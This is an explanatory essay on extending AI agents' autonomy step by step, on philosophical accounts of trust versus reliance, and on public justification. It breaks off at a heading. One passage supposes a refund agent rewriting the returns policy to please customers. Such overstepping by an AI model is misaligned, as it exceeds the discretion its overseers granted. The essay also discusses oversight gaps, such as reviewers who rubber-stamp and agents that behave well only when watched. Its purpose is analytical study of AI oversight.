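# Trust, public justification and the gradual extension of AI autonomy

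## What it means to give an AI system more autonomy

An AI agent is a software system, built on one or more AI models, that writes text and also takes actions such as searching files, operating other programs, sending messages or moving money. Its autonomy is the extent to which it does these things without a person directing or approving its steps. Companies and governments are now deciding how much autonomy to allow, and a common approach is to extend it gradually. Under this approach, called graduated autonomy, overseers relax their approval requirements as an agent proves reliable and restore them when it fails.

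Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer reports that a parcel arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the retailer's refund policy and proposes to pay back $60. In the first weeks, an employee reads every proposal and approves or rejects it before any money is sent. After some months with hardly any rejections, the retailer lets the agent pay refunds below $500 without approval, while the employee still reviews larger ones. Later, the employee stops approving any refunds in advance and reviews one in fifty at the end of each week. Eventually the retailer ends these weekly reviews too, and someone checks the agent's work only if there is a complaint or a discrepancy in the accounts.

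The agent itself may not have changed. The retailer has changed only the supervision, which means checking a system's actions closely enough to approve, correct or stop them. An employee who checks refunds before payment can prevent a mistake, while one who checks them on Friday can only recover the money or tighten the rules for the following week. Checking afterwards is usually tolerable for refunds, but it may not be for an agent that deletes records.

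Much of this is due to cost. If each proposal takes two minutes to read, one employee can read 240 in an eight-hour day, so reading the 2,000 that an agent produces each day would take nine employees. Oversight capacity is the amount of a system's activity that its overseers, human or automated, can examine and correct in time. Once the agent's output exceeds that capacity, the retailer must hire more people, slow the agent down or leave some proposals unread.

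A retailer that leaves an agent's work unread relies on the agent, because it acts on the expectation that the agent will work. Reliance is compatible with almost any attitude, including the resignation of a manager who expects trouble but has no staff to check for it. Trust is reliance plus something more, and philosophers disagree about what that is and whether a machine is the kind of thing one can properly trust. At the retailer, the clearest sign of trust would be a manager who has the staff to check but chooses to check less. The usual reason for that choice is a track record, the evidence of how the system has behaved in use.

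### From advice to numbers

The refund case is close to what developers recommend. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* repeatedly discusses refunds, and advises human oversight of sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, including large refunds, "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". It also advises builders to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether the tool can change data or only read it, whether anyone can undo the action, what permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The guide does not specify how much confidence is enough or who must have it.

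A simulation in *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) illustrates the effect of moving a threshold. A refund agent worked through 200 invented requests and proposed 847 actions. Automatic rules allowed 423 and blocked 312, for instance because a refund exceeded the limit or the agent tried to access customer records without permission. The remaining 112 went to a person. When the researchers replayed the same actions with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000, 89 of the 312 blocked actions would have gone through. That count measures speed but not whether the 89 actions were right, which a careful retailer would want to know before raising the limit.

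Removing checks also matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of which must go right, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, as *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) sets out. At 95 per cent per step, a four-step refund succeeds about 81 per cent of the time, and a twenty-step task only 36 per cent. Real errors are seldom independent, and an agent that notices and corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula. Still, a person who checks between steps can catch errors before they affect later steps, and an agent with more autonomy has fewer of these checks.

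### Autonomy as a design choice

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice and does not simply follow from its ability. They define autonomy by how far developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. To show that developers can choose the level, they take one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and vary only the user's role while keeping the model and tools the same.

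| Role of the user | What the agent does | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request, for example by suggesting searches or completing code | Plans and controls the whole workflow |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan with the user and takes a share of the tasks | Edits the agent's work or takes over a task at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the work, asking for expertise and preferences | Comments, pauses the work or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
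| Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies a password, or says yes or no |
| Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

On this view, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy, while a less capable one may work alone on a simple, well-defined job. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, yet it may do sums all day without supervision. The retailer can therefore reduce the agent's agency by removing its access to the payment system, or leave the access in place and reduce its autonomy by requiring approval.

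The refund agent fits the five roles imperfectly. When the employee must click to approve every payment, they have an operator's veto but do none of an operator's planning. Under the $500 threshold, the employee is an approver. Under weekly sampling, they are between an approver and an observer, because they can no longer stop a payment but can still reverse one or rewrite the rules. The roles fit poorly because Feng and colleagues describe one user with one task, while the retailer is supervising thousands of small decisions. A ladder for coding agents in *Soei* (2026) fits better. The person begins by applying every change, then approves edits, then reviews only the items flagged as doubtful, then audits samples, and at the top sets policy and reads the audits.

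Autonomy and capability are hard to separate in practice. Developers can choose the formal rule for when an agent needs approval, but the rule's effect depends on the person who gives approval. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a disengaged approver may rubber-stamp requests. They also point out that an agent that can do something risky after one simple approval is about as dangerous as one that needs none. To measure autonomy, they propose that an evaluator run the agent without help, add user involvement in rounds until the agent passes a set of tasks, and assign the level at which it passed. This finds the least help an agent needs, which is close to a measure of capability. The argument that autonomy is a design choice still holds, but only as a claim about what developers may decide. It does not guarantee that an approval step written into a product will lead to any actual supervision.

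### Three decisions that share a vocabulary

"Giving AI more autonomy" can mean that a shopper hands over a chore, a company automates a service desk or a country lets AI settle public questions, and the same evidence will not justify all three.

A user who relaxes supervision of a personal tool mostly risks their own affairs. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks and save money* describes Megan Roszak, an executive coach in San Francisco who got $250 back by letting an agent called Fo return online purchases. If Fo bungles a return, Roszak bears most of the loss and can go back to doing returns by hand. But other parties can limit what a user delegates. Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned agents from transacting on consumers' behalf, and the economist Neale Mahoney argues that firms have an incentive to ban them because the agents cost them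 revenue.

An organisation that deploys a system decides for other people how much autonomy it has, as when a retailer chooses the refund threshold that its customers live with. L'Oréal decides by type of task, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI*. On two of its brand websites, an agent resolves order-status requests without a human, in preapproved wording, while a human adviser still asks the software for each discount code. When such systems err, the organisation may try to deny responsibility. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that the airline would grant a bereavement discount retroactively. The customer relied on that advice to buy a full-fare ticket to a family funeral, and later sued. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that the customer should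 have checked elsewhere, but the tribunal did not accept this.

Organisations also collect the track record, and they may not collect all of it. An overpaid refund appears in the accounts, but a customer who gives up after the agent wrongly refuses them may leave no trace beyond a closed case. Hindustan Times' *'AI won'* relays one such complaint from LinkedIn without verifying it. Swapnil Gupta described spending twenty minutes with a chatbot over a refund of ₹820, with no way to reach a human. One anecdote can't show how common this experience is, but it does identify people whose evidence a retailer could easily miss.

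When a society gives AI authority over public matters, people cannot opt out by switching to another provider. In November 2026 this possibility became the subject of an open dispute under the name "Handoverism". The newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #196*, asks how people who build very powerful AI will avoid handing power over to it, and suggests that if they cannot, perhaps they should not build it. Some critics say that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, plans a handover; thezvi thinks there is no plan. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the accusations at length on Twitter. A track record alone cannot settle this kind of dispute. Years of faultless refunds would show that a system handles refunds well, but not that it has legitimacy, the standing to make decisions for others.

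### What agents can do in late 2026

All three decisions have become more urgent because agents can now carry out long pieces of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents were completing without help 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely by type of task, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves finished models to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate, and the news site Infobae repeats this caution in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de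 investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

The same article reports that each OpenAI researcher now runs the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. At peak times, two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once. A researcher who spent a full working day only checking this work would have roughly ten minutes for each hour of it. Some researchers said that agents still produce "slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it.

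Progress is also hard to gauge from outside. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes this point in the title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement than in coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. This is a problem for graduated autonomy, because a track record accumulates more slowly on work that is hard to check, where supervision is also hardest to replace.

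### The claim that autonomy should follow trust

The claim is that an AI system's autonomy should grow as trust in it is established. "Established" can mean that people have come to trust the system, or that they have good grounds to. Either can happen without the other, since a manager may stop reading a system's proposals out of boredom, and a cautious public may withhold trust from a system that deserves it. Only the second, stronger meaning justifies more autonomy. It requires warranted trust, which the system's actual trustworthiness causes and which would fall if that trustworthiness fell.

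Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, express the claim as a formula, which makes its difficulties easier to see. Their agent earns autonomy one skill at a time. For each batch of consecutive outputs, they calculate a correction rate, the share that a human had to correct. The agent moves up a tier when this rate is lower than it was three batches earlier and no higher than a fixed ceiling, enough outputs pass an automatic quality score (if a validated one exists), and a human records an authorisation. It moves down automatically if corrections rise too far or it receives material too unlike what it has seen. Developers' written commitments to extend autonomy are mostly less exact.

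A low correction rate may mean that the agent is competent and deserves trust, or that the reviewer has stopped reading carefully, as Weber and Taneja point out. They recommend monitoring the reviewer too, by occasionally planting test items. Read literally, their formula would never promote an agent that made no mistakes from the start, because a correction rate of zero cannot fall. Their pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts in each arm and another AI model as judge, tested whether the system could measure quality and recover from a change of topic, but not whether the rule promotes the right agents.

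In Weber and Taneja's scheme, someone in the organisation using the agent, typically a professional whose methods it has learned, must be convinced before authorising more autonomy. That seems right for a coach who wants help drafting notes. The coach's clients have rights over the recording of their sessions, which Weber and Taneja insist on settling beforehand, but the promotion formula gives clients no part in deciding whether the agent may advise them unsupervised. The retailer's customers are in the same position.

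## How philosophers separate trust from reliance

Philosophers largely agree about reliance but disagree about the extra factor that turns it into trust. Ferrario (2025) observes in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that people rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and tides alike.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by what people feel when things go wrong. Something we merely rely on can disappoint us, but someone we trust can betray us, or at least let us down. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had counted on his routine and not on his goodwill.

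Baier also describes shoppers who keep buying from a local shop where someone has poisoned the food, because they have nowhere else to go. They may rely on new security guards to scare off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on him to want his customers unharmed. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could harm you through ill will or indifference, without expecting them to.

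### Candidates for the extra factor

Philosophers have raised two objections to the idea that goodwill separates trust from reliance. First, people often trust without assuming goodwill, as when a patient trusts a doctor simply for being professional, an example that Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, credits to Onora O'Neill. Second, relying on goodwill is not always trust, since a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Karen Jones at first kept goodwill and added that the truster expects the trusted person to be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on them. She later dropped goodwill, rejecting the narrow reading of it as friendly feeling and arguing that a broad reading meant little more than "some positive motive".

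Russell Hardin instead explained trustworthiness by self-interest. On his view, trustworthy people want to keep their relationship with you, so they treat your interests as part of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he likes to fantasise about them. He has an interest in keeping the relationship, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why.

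Katherine Hawley argues that trusting people means believing they have a commitment to do something and relying on them to meet it, whatever their motive. If a man counts on his partner to cook every night, but knows that she never agreed to, he relies on her without trusting her to do it. Andrew Kirton replied with the case of a sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, while the sailor and other enlisted men were struggling in the water. He trusted the rescuers to ignore that duty. When they followed it, he felt betrayed, even though they had kept their commitment.

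Richard Holton distinguishes trust from reliance by the attitude of the person who trusts. He argues that to trust people is to rely on them while treating them as responsible for what they do, which includes being ready to feel betrayed. Critics reply that people sometimes fail us by accident, when feeling betrayed would be out of place. Zac Cogley adds that philosophers use betrayal as the standard test for trust but have seldom examined what betrayal is.

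Nguyen departs furthest from Baier by arguing that we can trust objects. Trust in this sense is a settled disposition not to question whether something will work, and it comes in degrees. A walker who trusts firm ground thinks about other things, but on a muddy field full of gopher holes the same walker tests each step, and so relies on the ground without trusting it. Nguyen compares the betrayal a climber feels when a rope fails to feeling betrayed by one's own hands or memory, because the climber had treated the rope as part of their own ability to act. Nguyen offers this as one form of trust among others, not as a replacement for them.

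These accounts differ in what they require of the trusted party, and therefore in whether a machine could qualify.

| Extra factor | What the trusted party needs | Could a present-day AI system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier, early Jones) | Care for the person who trusts | Not on the usual assumption that it has no will or motives |
| Interest in the relationship (Hardin) | A stake of its own in keeping the relationship going | Doubtful, though the company that sells it may have such a stake |
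| Commitment (Hawley) | A commitment to do the task | Only in a stretched sense, through its design or role |
| Readiness to feel betrayed (Holton) | Responsibility for its actions | People may feel betrayed by it, but holding it responsible seems misplaced |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | Nothing, because the attitude belongs to the person who trusts | Yes, as a rope could |

### The argument that trusting AI is a category mistake

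Sceptics accept that people rely on AI but deny that anyone can properly trust it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the usual argument in three steps:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
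3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

Mark Ryan and Thomas Metzinger are among the philosophers who argue this way. Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI and then called its guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

The argument is that asking whether an AI system is trustworthy makes no sense, however well the system works, just as it makes no sense to ask what colour a number is. As Zanotti and colleagues point out, this also rules out calling a system untrustworthy, which conflicts with some other criticism of AI. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, describes the view that people should distrust AI by default. That view draws support from algorithms that judges and parole officers used to predict reoffending and that showed bias against marginalised groups. Anyone who says that such an algorithm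 deserves distrust, and not only that it is inaccurate, cannot also hold that asking whether it is trustworthy is meaningless.

Pepijn Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reaches the sceptics' conclusion differently, by considering the purpose of trust. Depending on other people makes us vulnerable, but people, unlike cars, can respond to being counted on. When you trust a friend with a secret, your trust gives the friend an extra reason to keep it, which reduces the risk you are taking. Trusting a car does not make a breakdown less likely, and trusting YouTube's algorithm does not improve its recommendations. Al concludes that trust serves no purpose here and that we merely rely on these systems. The argument allows for trust in dogs and institutions, which can respond to it. It also implies that a hospital whose staff are indifferent to patients' trust is not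 trustworthy, even if the care is perfect.

Al's examples are recommendation and navigation software. An agent built on a language model takes its instructions in words, and the wording can affect what it does, so telling it "I'm counting on you" may change its behavior. Reacting to a phrase still falls short of treating another person's dependence as a reason. Chen discusses how developers might bring agents closer to this by designing training rewards that teach them to respond to trust. If they succeeded, Al's objection would apply only to some systems, depending on their training, and not to AI in general.

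Chen also challenges the second premise of the three-step argument, replying that AI systems have a kind of purpose that comes from the people who design and use them. But a sceptic can say that, if so, we are trusting those people rather than the AI systems. Most other replies reject the first premise.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

One such reply defines trust by what the trusting person stops doing. Baier herself later wrote, in a passage that Ferrario quotes, that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Mariarosaria Taddeo, who studied artificial agents that deal with one another, developed this idea into a theory. She treats trust as a property of relationships such as reliance, measured by how much effort the relationship saves the trusting agent. The less the agent supervises, the more it trusts. This definition doesn't require goodwill, so it applies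 easily to machines. It also implies that Kant's neighbours did trust him if they had stopped checking other clocks, which Baier's followers will regard as a reason to reject it.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi distinguish three forms of trust by whether someone monitors what they rely on and whether they believe it is trustworthy. Simple trust is relying without monitoring and without any belief about trustworthiness. Reflective trust is the belief alone. Paradigmatic trust combines the belief with the absence of monitoring. Their example is a group of doctors who use the same diagnostic tool. One doctor has used it many times, knows its patterns of error and has stopped checking it for that reason, which is paradigmatic trust. A more cautious colleague also thinks the tool is good, but only under supervision, and keeps checking. An enthusiast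 stops checking because the interface is pleasant and other people recommend it. A doctor who started a few days ago sensibly checks everything because she has no basis yet for a belief.

Ferrario's 2025 article goes further and treats trust as a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a system. His example is Bob, a lung specialist who follows an AI system's reading of X-rays when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Bob's colleagues do equally well, but Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has a data engineer build him a special interface. His results take more time and effort to reach, so by this measure he trusts the system less than his colleagues do.

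Hospital rules may require Bob to keep checking however good the system is. To allow for this, Ferrario borrows a second element from a mathematical model by Michele Loi and colleagues, in which trust also rises with the expected gain from relying. Suppose, with invented figures, that each correct decision by a refund agent saves the retailer $2 of staff time and each wrong one costs $50. A manager who is 97 per cent confident in the agent expects to gain 0.97 × $2 − 0.03 × $50, or $0.44 per decision. At 99 per cent confidence the expected gain is $1.48, so the manager's trust has risen although the checks have stayed the same. This seems right when the manager has become more confident. But a bigger saving per decision would also raise the expected gain, and it is odd to say that a manager trusts an agent more because it saves more money.

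### Discretion and function

Philip Nickel proposes that trusting a medical AI system means giving it discretionary authority, for example over a diagnosis. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* adopts a version of this view and adds that the user must first assess the system. A doctor who checks every recommendation against the current guidelines has not handed over any judgement, and so does not trust the system in this sense. The idea fits graduated autonomy well. A retailer who lets an agent pay refunds below $500 without approval has given it discretion over only those payments.

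Baier had already discussed the limits of discretion. She analysed trust as a three-part relation in which one person places a thing in another's care. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because they think it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind. A refund agent that rewrote the returns policy to please customers would make the same mistake. On this view, a system can fail to be trustworthy by doing more than it was trusted to do, even if it does the extra work well.

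Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, define trustworthiness rather than the attitude of the person who trusts. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function, and that the context determines what degree is enough. Some functions come from the designer's intentions. Others come from history. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood benefited our ancestors and helps to explain why hearts still exist. When the two kinds of function conflict, the historical one takes priority on their account. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer detector whose design leaves it unable to recognise ordinary tumours. It does everything its designer intended but is still untrustworthy, because detecting tumours is what keeps such devices in existence.

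This account can also explain why the requirements for trustworthy AI vary. Simion and Kelp suggest that a credit-scoring system owes people an explanation, because someone refused a mortgage needs to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system, they suggest, may not owe one to patients who could not understand it.

The tumour case is easy because hospitals and patients want the same thing from the detector, but the refund case is harder. If retailers keep buying refund agents mainly to save money, an agent that wrongly turns away difficult customers might be fulfilling the function that explains its survival. Simion and Kelp could reply that such agents also survive because they settle customers' claims. But someone would still have to decide whose benefit counts, because we can't work that out from the agents' commercial success.

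### Trusting the people behind the system

Al proposes that we direct trust and blame at AI developers and at the people and institutions who use AI. Blaming a company may change what it does, whereas blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn will not change the next route it suggests. The proposal also guards against companies evading responsibility, as Air Canada tried to do by describing its chatbot as a separate legal entity.

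Nguyen accepts that people hold designers to account but doubts that all trust in objects is really trust in their makers. The developers of machine-learning systems often do not understand how those systems work, so confidence in the developers is less reason to trust the system than it would be for a simple tool. Objects also change after they leave their makers. A climber with an old rope needs to know whether it is still sound, and cannot learn that from the manufacturer's good intentions. A retailer is in a similar position after it connects an AI agent to its payment system and writes instructions for it.

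Ferrario and Loi suggest that the public often trusts an AI system and its user as a pair. A patient trusts a doctor who uses a diagnostic tool, and the doctor's checks are part of what makes the pair trustworthy. This leads to what they call an apparent paradox, that the public can trust AI only if it trusts the users of AI not to trust the AI completely. Trust in the pair also creates a problem for extending autonomy in steps. When a retailer lets an AI agent issue refunds without an employee's approval, it removes half of the pair that its customers had reason to trust. The pair's record is weaker evidence about the agent alone.

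### When trust is warranted

Trust can be well or badly founded. Alon Jacovi and colleagues, whose account Ferrario and Loi discuss, define trust in an AI system as the belief that it will uphold certain "contracts", meaning explicit requirements such as accuracy or non-discrimination. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of upholding it. Trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, which suggests an experiment in which researchers make the system more or less trustworthy and see whether people's trust changes.

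Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. The intrinsic source is the system's own reasoning, when users can follow it and find that it agrees with theirs. For example, an employee might read a refund agent's explanation and see that it applied the same policy clause she would have. The extrinsic source is the system's behaviour, as measured by a trustworthy evaluation. This includes test results and track records, so graduated autonomy depends mainly on the extrinsic source. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations can justify users in checking a system less. An explanation does not make an algorithm more accurate, and a doctor who uses one to look for errors is monitoring the system, not trusting it.

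Trust can be correct and still unwarranted. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a patient who trusts an excellent doctor only because the doctor is a remote friend of the patient's sister-in-law. Similarly, suppose two managers stop approving a refund agent's decisions in advance, and the agent is right 99 per cent of the time. One manager stopped because the vendor gave an impressive demonstration. The other had 300 randomly chosen proposals checked against the policy and found three mistakes. Both managers' trust is correct, but only the second manager's is warranted.

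If the agent is replaced with one that looks identical but is wrong 20 per cent of the time, the demonstration goes just as smoothly and the first manager still stops checking. The second manager finds about 60 mistakes in the sample and keeps the approvals in place. Only the second manager's trust in the original agent was warranted, because it depended on how good the agent was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses "warranted" more broadly, would call the first manager's trust well-grounded, since the original agent was trustworthy, but not justified, since the evidence was poor.

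*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* argues that unexamined trust is open to objection even when it turns out well, because we should judge the general practice as well as the single case. People who trust without examining what they trust are likely to do the same with something untrustworthy, and in medicine the consequences can be devastating.

Ferrario and Loi observe that warrant does not determine how much to trust. The second manager might take three mistakes in 300 as a reason to stop checking refunds of every size, including rare $5,000 claims that the sample barely included. The agent's real quality would have caused that trust, but the trust would still be excessive. Calibrated trust, a term John Lee and Katrina See introduced for automation, also requires that the level of trust should match what the system can do.

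### The reviewer who stops checking from fatigue

Fatigue is a hard case for the monitoring account. Suppose an employee who can read 240 refund proposals in a day receives 400. By mid-afternoon she approves whatever appears on the screen, though she still thinks the agent makes mistakes. She relies on the agent and has stopped monitoring it, but it would be strange to say she trusts it.

If trust is just reliance without monitoring, a reviewer who stops checking a system because she is tired trusts it. Ferrario and Loi accept that simple trust can result from a lack of time, and they call such trust defective. But they still count it as trust, which wrongly puts her in the same broad category as a manager who examined the evidence and chose to check less. Their stricter definition, justified and warranted paradigmatic trust, handles the case better because a belief that the system is trustworthy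 must cause the reduction in monitoring. They exclude, for instance, a doctor who has read good test results for a tool but has no freedom to supervise it and wishes he had. His belief is sound, but it is not why he fails to check. The definition also excludes the tired reviewer, because she does not have the belief at all.

Ferrario (2025) holds that all reliance involves some level of trust, so the question becomes how much trust the reviewer has. Less monitoring raises the level and low confidence lowers it, so her level depends on how his model weighs the two. Ferrario acknowledges that the model doesn't yet explain how people form their confidence, and that nobody has tested it systematically. He can say that her reliance is poorly calibrated, since nothing about the agent's quality caused it, but then calibration, not the level of trust, distinguishes her from the careful manager.

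Nguyen's account gives a clearer answer because it concerns dispositions, and a person can remain disposed to question something even when she is too exhausted to do so. Suppose the retailer halved the reviewer's workload. If she went back to reading proposals, she had never trusted the agent, but she may have trusted it if she still did not read them.

The monitoring account therefore has to add that trust means checking less because one thinks the system deserves it. This again makes trust reliance plus an extra factor, but the factor is now in the mind of the person who trusts, so a machine's lack of goodwill is no obstacle. The retailer's records, like a low correction rate, cannot show whether checking fell for this reason, so a fall in monitoring is not evidence of trust until someone finds out why it happened.

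### Where the debate stands

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, present their article as the first survey of this debate in the specialised literature, and they keep the formula of trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". They contrast two ways to establish that a system is reliable, transparency about how it works and computational reliabilism. Computational reliabilism holds that people can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if there are good grounds for thinking that it is mostly right, such as validation, robustness tests, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. On the extra factor, Durán and Pozzi contrast those who resist trust in AI with those who advocate it.

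Ferrario, who combines an overview with an argument for his own position, sees no foreseeable end to the dispute. He also thinks that experiments on trust in AI have not produced consistent evidence. He suggests that research should concentrate on reliance, though he expects that some scholars will always defend a richer notion of trust modelled on relations between people.

A retailer can make much of the decision to extend an agent's autonomy without settling whether it trusts the agent or only relies on it. Philosophers on both sides accept that reliability is necessary, so the retailer needs evidence of it either way. The disagreement has practical consequences in two places.

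Whether to give an AI system more autonomy depends partly on why it behaves well. In Baier's example of a shop, customers who rely on the guards lose their grounds for reliance when the guards go home. Supervision has the same role for an AI agent, and graduated autonomy removes it in stages. If an agent behaves well only because someone checks its work, its good record is no reason to stop checking. Philosophers who hold that trust requires goodwill want something in the trusted party that will last when nobody is watching. An AI system may not need goodwill, but it does need a stable cause of good behaviour that does not depend on supervision.

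The distinction also matters for responsibility. If Al is right that trust belongs with developers and users, a retailer may still remove an approval step once the agent has proved reliable. But an apology from the software would not help a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, and the retailer would have to name a person who answers for decisions that employees no longer see.

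## What the public is owed before decisions are handed over

A customer who dislikes a retailer's refund agent can usually shop elsewhere, but someone who depends on a disability benefit cannot choose another government. Suppose a benefits agency has tested an AI system that applies the eligibility rules to claims and decides whom to pay, and now wants the system to decide alone. Some claimants believe a machine should never judge how ill a person is, while some taxpayers care mainly about cost and fraud. The agency can't please everyone, so it needs a way to tell which objections should stop it from going ahead.

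Political philosophers treat this kind of problem as one of public justification, which means giving the people subject to a rule or decision reasons they could accept despite their different values.

### Reasons that people with different values could accept

John Rawls observed that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and what makes a life good, yet the state enforces the same laws on all of them. If the only argument for a law comes from one group's religion, everyone else lives under that group's authority. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls therefore argued that political power is proper only when officials exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. On basic matters, officials should appeal to public reasons, such as equal liberty, fair opportunity and widely accepted science.

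David Estlund argues that even if the Pope had direct access to God's will, the state could not justify coercing atheists by citing Catholic doctrine, because atheists would have no reason of their own to think the doctrine true. An AI system that is usually right for reasons nobody can follow puts citizens in a similar position, unless they have some independent way to check its results.

Gerald Gaus dropped the requirement that people share the same reasons. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he held that a rule is justified when each person has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. A religious charity worker and a cost-conscious economist might accept the same benefit rules on different grounds. Anyone with sufficient reason to prefer no rule effectively has a veto.

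The agency should have to defend automated decisions against the present scheme, run by caseworkers, because that is the actual alternative. A claimant who expects to do worse under automation than under caseworkers has a reason to refuse it. Comparing automation with no benefit at all would miss this objection, since almost every claimant has reason to accept automated decisions if the alternative is nothing.

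Rawls and Gaus both ask what people could accept, rather than what they do accept. Rawls had in mind reasonable people, who want fair terms of cooperation and recognise that others can disagree with them in good faith. Gaus asked what people would conclude after a respectable amount of good reasoning. On these views, actual acceptance is neither necessary nor sufficient for justification. A claimant committing fraud may hate a system that detects it, but has no complaint that others need to answer. Thousands of claimants may tick a consent box without learning that the system handles their illness badly. Opinion polls measure actual acceptance, so even if a majority favours automation, it may still owe the minority better reasons.

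With this idealisation, officials can always say that objectors would agree if they thought more carefully. Consulting real claimants does not remove this danger, but it makes it harder for the agency to invent their views.

### Whether justified rules sustain trust

Kevin Vallier argues that public justification also helps sustain social trust, the belief that most people in one's society, including strangers, will follow its shared moral rules. In *Must Politics Be War?* (2019), he reasons roughly as follows. People trust strangers when they expect them to comply with the rules. Threats can produce compliance, but they work poorly where nobody is watching. A publicly justified rule gives each person a reason of their own to comply, so others can expect compliance without threats. People can also hold one another to the rule without imposing values that some reject, so trust can survive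 deep disagreement.

The argument holds only if social trust responds to how institutions treat people, and if people with different values have reason to accept the institutions that raise it. Vallier defends these premises, which are partly empirical and partly philosophical, in *Trust in a Polarized Age* (2020). He wrote during a long decline in trust in the United States, where the share of people who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46 per cent in 1972 to 34 per cent in 2018.

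In *Making and Breaking Social Capital* (2005), Staffan Kumlin and Bo Rothstein used Swedish surveys to compare trust among people with different experiences of the welfare state. People who had contact with universal services tended to trust other people more, while those who had contact with needs-tested programmes, in which officials judge each claimant, tended to trust them less. One explanation is that needs-testing makes claimants suspect arbitrary treatment, which public justification is supposed to rule out. But people who claim needs-tested benefits differ from other people in many ways, and statistical controls can't account for all of those differences.

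Other findings make the link look weaker. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc found that trust among the descendants of immigrants to the United States varied with the country their ancestors came from, which suggests that families pass on trust regardless of the institutions they live under. In China, around 60 per cent of people tell the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted, although the state does not justify its rules in the way Vallier has in mind. However, Jan Delhey and colleagues found that Chinese respondents tend to be thinking of a narrower circle of people when they answer. Trusting societies may also find it easier to build fair institutions, so the causation may run the other way.

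Public justification depends on the reasons people have, while trust, which the surveys measure, depends on what they believe. A rule that everyone has reason to accept will not raise trust if nobody knows the reasons, and skilful publicity could raise trust in a rule that many people have reason to reject. Vallier's argument therefore gives the agency some reason to expect that people will trust it less if it doesn't explain a system, but the agency can't treat trust as proof that its policy is justified.

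### The duty to explain power

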